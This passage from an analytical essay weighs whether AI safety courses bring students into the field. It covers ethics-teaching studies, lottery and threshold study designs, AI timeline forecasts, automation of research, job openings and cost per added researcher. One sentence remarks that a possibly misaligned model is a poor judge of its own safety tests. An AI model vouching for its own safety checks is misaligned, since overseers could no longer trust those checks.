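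Students' stated plans were a poor guide to what they bought. The correlation between planning to avoid factory-farmed meat and buying meat was −0.22, so the plans could account for about 5% (0.22²) of the variation in purchases. An intention to work in AI safety may be an even weaker guide to what a student does. She can act on a plan about lunch the same day, but to work in AI safety she might have to hold on to her intention for years, turn down better-paid work and get a job offer.

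### Changing attitudes in computer science

Computer science students are more like the people who take AI safety courses, but the studies of them mostly measure attitudes. Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto added two ethics sessions on contact tracing during the pandemic to a programming course. Somerset's *Notes on : 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'* gives the results for 217 students who had the sessions and 624 in a different course who did not. On a 42-point scale of interest in ethical issues and confidence in dealing with them, the average score rose from 28.1 to 32.4 among students who had the sessions and from 27.9 to 28.2 among those who did not.

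Students who had the two sessions gained 3.9 points more than those who didn't, a substantial effect for so little teaching. But the students chose their own courses, and women made up 24% of the group that had the sessions and 38% of the other group. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports that instructors at Northeastern University also found better attitudes and more motivation after modules of no more than two class periods.

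These gains may need to be renewed with further teaching. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla et al., 2026) summarises a later study in which Horton's team found that scores fell between semesters and recovered when students had another module. Having several modules in one semester raised students' confidence no more than having one. An AI safety instructor who surveys her class in the last week may therefore be measuring its enthusiasm at a peak.

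Horton and colleagues later examined whether the modules helped students on work placements recognise and handle ethical problems. They write in their abstract, in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*, that the results suggest a benefit but need further study. This question is closer to what an AI safety instructor wants to know about students who take jobs outside AI safety, but the study doesn't cover which jobs students choose.

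Abdalla and colleagues asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about jobs. All came from institutions that taught AI ethics in some form. Respondents ranked pay highest and ethical concerns lowest of six named considerations, and one said they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Among those who had applied to a company involved in a practice that worried them, only 55% said that learning more made them less likely to apply there.

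The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that ethics teaching failed. Students who had never studied ethics might have ranked ethics even lower. But the survey shows how much a course has to compete with. An AI safety course has an advantage because it can point students towards particular jobs and fellowships, some well paid, instead of only warning them about employers to avoid.

These studies make it plausible that a semester-long AI safety course could change some students' careers, but their effect sizes can't be applied to such a course. A semester involves far more teaching than two visits or one discussion, which should make its effect larger, but many of the students already lean towards the field, so the course has less room to change their plans.

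### A lottery for seats

The cleanest way to measure the course's effect on careers would be to admit applicants by lottery. Those admitted and those turned away would then have, on average, the same plans, grades and friends in the field, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the course. The difficulty is getting a large enough sample.

A useful standard is 80% power at 5% significance. A real effect of the stated size would then show up as statistically significant in 80% of such lotteries, and a course with no effect would appear to have one in only 5%. The smallest rise that a lottery could detect this reliably is roughly

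2.8 × √[p(1 − p) × (1/winners + 1/losers)]

where p is the share of losers who enter the field. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power.

Harvard had 274 people on its interest form and 65 students. If 10% of those without seats would enter AI safety, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 4.3 percentage points. The lottery could reliably detect only a rise at least 2.8 times that size, or about 12 percentage points. The share entering AI safety would have to rise from 10% to 22%, which is about eight more people in a class of 65.

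An effect of eight points, the size Porter and Serra found, would mean about five more people. Most instructors would be very pleased with that, but a single lottery would fail to detect it more than half the time. Five such courses pooled, with 325 seats and 1,370 applicants, could detect a rise of about five points. These figures are slightly optimistic, because outcomes vary more among the winners if the course works. Allowing for that, the smallest detectable rise is about 14 points for one course and six for five pooled.

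Barak's staff at Harvard chose students by their homework, interest and background, not at random. All three could also help someone get a job in AI safety, so comparing the 65 admitted students with the roughly 200 others wouldn't separate the effect of the course from the effect of those advantages.

Barak or another instructor could still use a lottery without admitting people who couldn't do the work. The staff would mark the entry assignment, set a pass mark and draw lots among everyone who passed. If 130 people passed and 65 got in, the smallest rise researchers could detect from one course would be about 15 points instead of 12, because there would be fewer people who lost the draw to compare with.

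The charity Animal Advocacy Careers has already run randomised trials of a nine-week online course and of one-hour career advice calls, registering its plans for both in advance. It warned that methodological difficulties kept the results from being conclusive. In its review of 2020, it said that for one service it had randomly assigned half the applicants to receive nothing, and would not do so again. People lose out when a service turns them away despite having room. An oversubscribed seminar has to turn people away in any case, so choosing students by lottery would change who misses out but not how many.

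Not everyone would stick to the result of the draw. If a quarter of the winners declined their seats, a 12-point effect on those who attended would shrink to nine points in a comparison of all winners with all losers. Researchers should still compare everyone by the original draw, because people who decline a seat may be less interested than those who take it. Losers might also watch the lectures or join a reading group. The lottery would then measure how much a seat adds beyond those alternatives, which a university needs to know when deciding whether to fund more seats.

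### Admission thresholds and staggered starts

Where a lottery is unacceptable, researchers could compare applicants just above and just below an admission threshold. If a course admits everyone who scores at least 70 on the entry assignment, someone with 71 is probably much like someone with 69. A sudden difference in later careers at 70 would then be evidence that the course caused it. This works only if staff apply the cut-off strictly. If they raise keen students' marks from 69 to 70, the applicants just above the threshold will tend to be keener than those just below it.

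This method could work on old admissions records, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for a new class to graduate. But it uses only the applicants near the line. With 20 people on each side, the smallest detectable rise is about 27 points even by the lottery formula, so researchers would need to combine many courses. The result would also apply only to borderline applicants. They may gain more than the strongest applicants, who have other ways into the field.

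Researchers could also stagger the start of a course across universities. Ten universities might agree to offer the same seminar, with five chosen at random to begin in 2027 and five in 2028. All ten would collect applications in 2027, and researchers would follow the applicants from both groups. Coefficient Giving's offer to help universities copy Harvard's seminar would suit this design, if enough universities accepted.

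The applications matter because following whole departments would dilute the effect. If 65 of a department's 600 students took the seminar and it moved 10% of them into AI safety, the share of the department entering the field would rise by only about one percentage point.

Students at the same university also share teachers, friends and local employers, so 650 students at ten universities provide less evidence than 650 unconnected people. To adjust for this, researchers divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of students per university and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 65 students at each university and a correlation of just 0.02, the 650 provide as much evidence as about 285 unconnected people. Lotteries within each university avoid most of this loss, because winners and losers share the same surroundings. The staggered start also leaves only a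 year's gap between the groups, since some of the students who had to wait could take the seminar in 2028.

### Asking students what they would have done

All these designs need years and many students. An instructor with one class can instead ask students whether they would have made the same career choice without the course. One student might answer that they had already accepted a job in AI safety when they signed up, which a conversion rate would not show. Another might explain that she had planned a doctorate in databases until a project partner told her about a fellowship.

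Asking students for a percentage chance is more useful than asking for a yes or no. In the class of 60, suppose the 20 committed students who are now in AI safety each give a 90% chance that they would be there without the course, and the four newcomers each give 25%. The expected number without the course is 20 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.25, or 19, so the course appears to have added five people. The instructor should also ask the other 36. If they give an average chance of 3% that they would have entered the field without the course, it may have put off about one person, which would reduce the net effect to four.

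Small errors can change that estimate a lot. If the 20 committed students said 75% instead of 90% out of gratitude, it would rise from four to seven. Students may also misremember a vague interest as a firm plan, or the reverse. And they can't know what other chances would have come up, such as a friend inviting them to a reading group the following term.

Studies of grants and training suggest that people answer some of these questions better than others. In *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2018) asked participants in a business plan competition, whose winners received an average of $50,000, how likely they would be to have a firm, and how large it would be, if their result had been reversed. People in the control group estimated reasonably accurately how much winning would have raised their chance of running a firm, but greatly overestimated how much it would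 have increased the firm's size. In a study of training and cash grants for young people in Africa, Jakiela and co-authors found that participants had remarkably accurate beliefs about how the programs affected their choice of occupation.

The two accurate answers were about what people would be doing, not how well, and they are a reason to take students' estimates seriously. But McKenzie's control group had to imagine receiving money they hadn't won, while former students have to imagine not having taken a course they did take, often while talking to someone who taught them. Cash is also easier to reason about than a seminar that may have changed what a student found interesting.

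Adding up answers from different programmes can also count the same person more than once. A student might truthfully say that she would not be in AI safety without any one of her university course, the fellowship that followed and the organiser who told her to apply. If all three claimed credit for her, a funder who added up the claims would count three new researchers instead of one.

Instructors could reduce some of these errors by asking students on the first day how likely they are to work in AI safety in two years. Hindsight wouldn't affect the answers, but students might exaggerate if they thought it would help them get a seat. To discourage this, someone other than the instructor could collect the answers after admissions close. If several courses also admitted students by lottery, researchers could check the answers against the measured effect. If the answers implied that the courses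 raised the share of students working in AI safety by ten percentage points, but the lotteries showed a rise of five, similar courses without a lottery would have a reason to halve the rise implied by their own students' answers.

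## Whether the payoff comes soon enough, and at what cost

AI safety courses could be a poor investment even if researchers ran lotteries for seats and found that the courses lead some students into the field. Those students might not find useful work, or might find it too late to make a difference.

The case for investing in courses is that they reach more people than supervision does, that they change what some of those people go on to do, and that those people find useful work in time. Courses do reach more people, if reach means headcount. They plausibly change what some students go on to do, although nobody has measured the effect. Whether those students find useful work, and find it in time, depends mostly on hiring and on the pace of AI development, which instructors can't control.

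### How long students take to start work

A master's student who took a course in autumn 2025 could have started a safety job in mid-2026. A second-year undergraduate in the same class will graduate in 2028, and if she goes on to a doctorate, she will finish around 2033 or 2034. A first-year doctoral student could have started safety research soonest, by changing his thesis topic in early 2026.

These dates are two years later for a course that doesn't exist yet. A professor who starts planning one now, in November 2026, could probably first teach it in autumn 2027. Her second-year undergraduates would graduate in 2030, and any who went on to doctorates would finish around 2035 or 2036.

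Some students find work in the field before they graduate. Max, whose career story Asya collected, went to a retreat as an undergraduate and met someone who offered him a job as a teaching assistant at a machine learning bootcamp. That led to an internship at Redwood Research, for which he took a semester off. Adam, from the Harvard reading group, also left his studies for a while to work there. But Asya chose people whose careers had gone well, so most undergraduates will probably take longer.

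### When forecasters expect AI to do the research

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of an "automated coder" by mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave the same odds for mid-2030. Their forecasting group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

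They have since moved to much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

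Their main reason was a report by METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of reaching that speedup by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

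The estimate of 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). If AI accounted for 80% of that smaller acceleration, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Outsiders can't easily determine which figure is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

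OpenAI has published richer data and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is much less capable at real work than on benchmarks. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and nine minutes in Google's. He raised the OpenAI figure to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

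Other forecasters expect automation later. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used eight parameters instead of the 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It criticised the larger model because changing one parameter could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. By August the AI Futures Project had added two other methods, based on programmers' productivity and company revenue, and all three gave similar dates. But the group had made a large revision before, when its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had.

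The latest dates are from a panel of AI experts who answered a survey in April and May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median of 2047. To meet the survey's demanding definition, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

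Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from these definitions, since AI could take over research at AI companies years before it could do every office job cheaply. But Lifland and colleagues also gave a substantial chance that AI would automate all white-collar work before 2028. The experts' medians imply only about a 20% chance of general AI by 2039, so the two groups also disagree about the pace of progress.

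The experts may be updating too slowly. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, but METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts also answered months before METR's report on Anthropic came out.

### How much work students could do before then

The table below shows how many years a student from an autumn 2025 class could work on AI safety before four possible dates for automation. The dates come from Lifland and colleagues' latest forecast, Lifland's forecast in April, METR's simpler model and the expert survey. They refer to different milestones, so the columns show a range of possibilities rather than four estimates of the same event.

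| Student in autumn 2025 | Starts safety work | By end of 2027 | By mid-2030 | By mid-2032 | By mid-2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral student who changes topic | Early 2026 | 2 | 4½ | 6½ | 24½ |
| Master's student | Mid-2026 | 1½ | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Second-year undergraduate who takes a job | Mid-2028 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| Second-year undergraduate who first does a doctorate | Mid-2033 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

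The last row leaves out any safety research the student does during her doctorate. If she chose a safety topic as soon as she started, she would have about as many years of safety work as the undergraduate who took a job.

If automation arrives by the end of 2027, a course first taught that autumn would produce almost no research in time. The course could still be worthwhile, because nobody knows which scenario is right. Suppose a funder puts a 40% chance on automation arriving at the end of 2027, and 30% each on mid-2032 and mid-2050. The master's student's expected working time before automation is then 40% of 1.5 years, plus 30% of six, plus 30% of 24, or 9.6 years, and three-quarters of that comes from the slowest scenario.

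A year of work could be worth far more in the fast scenario, where the danger is close. For the master's student, it would have to be worth 12 times as much as a year in the slow scenario for the two scenarios to contribute equally. For an undergraduate who starts work in 2028, the fast scenario contributes nothing, no matter how much a year of work in it would be worth.

So even a funder who thinks automation in 2027 is quite likely could reasonably pay for courses as part of a broader plan. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and argues more generally that a good plan must work whether the decisive events come that year or later.

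A deliberate slowdown would also give students more time. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial slowdown in their forecast, but they are urging companies to pause or slow down. If they succeed, some students who now seem too late to contribute could do so.

### What automation does to the value of a new researcher

AI companies say their models already do a lot of research work, though most of the evidence is self-reported. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's overall progress had only about doubled in speed, so either the employees overestimated their productivity or something else was limiting the company's progress.

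Anthropic also said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. She works at METR but had no part in its report. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress, but outsiders can't check this.

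If these claims are roughly right, beginners have the most to lose. New researchers often start by reproducing a result, writing code for someone else's experiment or summarising papers. Harvard's head teaching assistant already worried that AI might make replication assignments too easy. A busy mentor may soon prefer to give this work to an AI agent rather than spend an hour explaining it to a student.

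On the other hand, someone has to decide what the agents should do and notice when they get it wrong. Suppose a project has ten steps and an agent has an 80% chance of getting each one right. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting the whole project right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each step would take a person 16 minutes, Naam's figure for OpenAI, the whole project would be less than three hours of human work. Agents can catch some of their own mistakes, so real projects should do better, but a person who can find the faulty step would still be very useful.

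METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training at Anthropic on its own, according to Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Safety research also particularly needs human checks, because a model that might be misaligned is a poor judge of whether its own safety tests are sound.

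This advantage may not last. In August the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results suggesting that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", the ability to choose promising research directions, on tasks with checkable answers. If that holds up on messier questions, AI could soon take over much of the work of directing research as well. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, thinks it plausible that AI's poor reasoning or imperfect alignment will delay the full automation of coding. If he is right, people who can improve AI's reasoning or alignment would be especially valuable just before coding is fully automated.

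Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher by comparing AI working alone with people working alone. Even if such an AI existed, people could still be useful, because a team of both might do better than either.

Over the next few years, automation will probably raise the value of graduates who can check AI's work and lower the value of those who can only follow instructions. Courses may need to spend more time on how an experiment can fail to support its conclusion. They still have to teach programming, because students who have never run an experiment will find it hard to spot a bad one.

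### Whether there are jobs

Newcomers aren't scarce, at least in number. MATS turns away most of its applicants. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research programmes this year, and BlueDot's head estimates that roughly the same number work full-time in the whole field.

Suppose the field has 2,500 workers, grows by 30% in a year and replaces the 10% who leave. At these rates, which are invented, it would have about 1,000 openings, less than half the number of people finishing programmes. The field would have to grow by 70% to 90% in a year, with the same departures, to have a post for everyone who finishes. Some of them are students who will go back to university, but the rest would also compete with experienced engineers and policy staff who never took a programme.

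Students at Georgia Tech and Harvard found that mentors are scarce too. But programmes are finding enough mentors to train at least 2,000 people a year, and the field probably can't hire that many. After a course, a first paid job is therefore likely to be harder to find than a mentor.

Asya argues that the field particularly needs people to start and run organisations that recruit and train others. Her team at Coefficient Giving gave more than $150 million to such work in 2025. She thinks many recent hires at large safety organisations could found or help lead one of these projects and would have more impact there. She has an interest because her team funds this work, but someone she quotes also describes many projects in the field that need a founder or a few more excellent staff.

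This fits with a shortage of junior posts. A field can have far more beginners than jobs for them and still lack people who could run the organisations that would employ them. Few students will be ready to run one straight after a course. Asya recommends the work to people who are entrepreneurial, socially skilled or good at operations, and most AI safety courses don't grade any of those qualities.

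Limited hiring also reduces what a course achieves. If a graduate takes a job that another good candidate would otherwise have taken, the field gains only the difference in how well the two would do it. This should matter less for courses that prepare students for work few others can do, or for jobs outside AI safety organisations.

### The Center for AI Safety's estimates

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a model of what several student programmes achieve for their cost, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as robustness against attacks. The modellers estimate each participant's total as:

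QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral adds up the value of the research over 60 years. Scientist-equivalence is how much an hour of someone's work is worth compared with a scientist's. A professor counts as 10, and an engineer or doctoral student as 0.1. A programme's benefit is its participants' QARYs with the programme minus their QARYs without it.

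In the modellers' simplest example, a $200,000 programme teaches ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They start work in two years and continue until year 60, and without the programme they would do nothing relevant to safety. Each produces 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs. The programme therefore produces 11.6, or 58 per million dollars. The full model gives these results:

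| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| One talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

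ML Safety Scholars, the closest of these to a university course, scored much lower than the student group or the stipends. The Center for AI Safety had run the programme itself, so the low score wasn't self-promotion. The biggest reason for the score was that the modellers believed the programme made little difference to how relevant its students' later research would be. That fits Woodside's survey, in which few of the graduates were newcomers.

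The comparison with a doctoral student is less fair. The modellers assumed that the student had ten times the average researcher's ability, while participants in ML Safety Scholars averaged about 0.9 times. A doctoral student of average ability would produce 0.87 QARYs, or 3.5 per million dollars, and ML Safety Scholars would look more than five times as cost-effective. One reader said they couldn't find the tenfold figure in the published code.

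The modellers also value research 20% less for each year it is delayed, so research done eight years from now is worth 0.8⁸, or 17%, as much as research done today. Their estimate for ML Safety Scholars is 6.4 QARYs, but it was 340 before they adjusted for time, productivity and people leaving AI. They discount later research mainly because early researchers can shape a small field more than later ones can. They think a 30% rate is also plausible. An even higher rate would make sense for people who fear early automation, and a lower one for people who think the best safety research must wait for more advanced models.

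The results depend even more on which research one considers relevant. The modellers say a programme's estimated benefit could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of what counts. They varied graduates' job prospects by only about a third in either direction, which may be too little now that so many people are finishing research programmes. They also count only a programme's own participants and subtract nothing for candidates who lose a job to one of them.

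They call their inputs first-pass guesses and say the results should inform decisions rather than determine them. The ranking is still a useful challenge to anyone planning a course, because it suggests that paying a few undergraduates to do research could achieve more per dollar than teaching a large class.

### What a $40,000 course might cost per researcher

The table below shows the estimated cost per researcher added to the field for a course funded by a $40,000 grant, which is close to the average for the Open Philanthropy course grants on record. The low case has 20 students, the middle case 35, as in Tokyo, and the high case 65, as at Harvard. The share of students who enter the field because of the course is a guess in every case. The highest value, 8%, is close to the effect that Porter and Serra found on women's choice of an economics degree.

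| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 35 | 65 |
| Share who enter the field because of the course | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| People the course brings in | 0.2 | 1.05 | 5.2 |
| Share who don't take a post from another good candidate | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Researchers added to the field | 0.05 | 0.53 | 5.2 |
| **Cost per added researcher** | **$800,000** | **$76,000** | **$7,700** |

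The low and high estimates differ by a factor of about 100, and the effect on students accounts for more of that difference than class size or hiring does. The result could be worse than the low case, because a course could put off as many people as it attracts. Teaching the course three times without another grant would cut each figure by two-thirds, though the university would have to pay for the later teaching.

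A doctoral place costs $250,000 in the Center for AI Safety's model. If half the students who received one would have done safety research anyway with other funding, the cost per added researcher would be $500,000. A course looks much cheaper in the middle case, but its grant doesn't pay for any research after the term ends. Recruiting a student through a course and then funding their doctorate costs about $326,000 in all, so a course is a bargain only if someone else will pay for the later training and research. Where good applicants outnumber funded places, funding another place may add more research than funding another course.

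Short programmes cost about as much as courses for each person they bring into the field. AI Safety Camp, in which newcomers try safety research in teams, proposed a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates that 5% to 10% of participants become safety researchers because of the camp. Assuming 100 participants a year, the camp would cost $6,000 to $60,000 for each person it brings in, compared with $38,000 for the middle-case course before allowing for displaced candidates. But if none of the people who didn't answer the camp's survey changed careers because of the camp, the rate would be 1.6%, and the cost per person would be $37,500 to $187,500.

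ML Safety Scholars cost more per student because it paid stipends. To match the course's $38,000 per person brought into the field, it would have had to bring in about 8% of the 104 people it admitted, compared with 3% for the course. That is possible, since its graduates studied for many more hours.

None of these costs are adjusted for when people start their careers. At the model's 20% discount, a career that begins in 2033 is worth about a fifth as much as the same career beginning in 2026. So recruiting an undergraduate for $76,000 and waiting for her to finish a doctorate would be no better value than paying about $363,000 for someone who could start immediately, not counting any useful research she did in the meantime. An instructor could shorten the wait by keeping some seats for master's students, or by helping undergraduates find paid research for the following summer.
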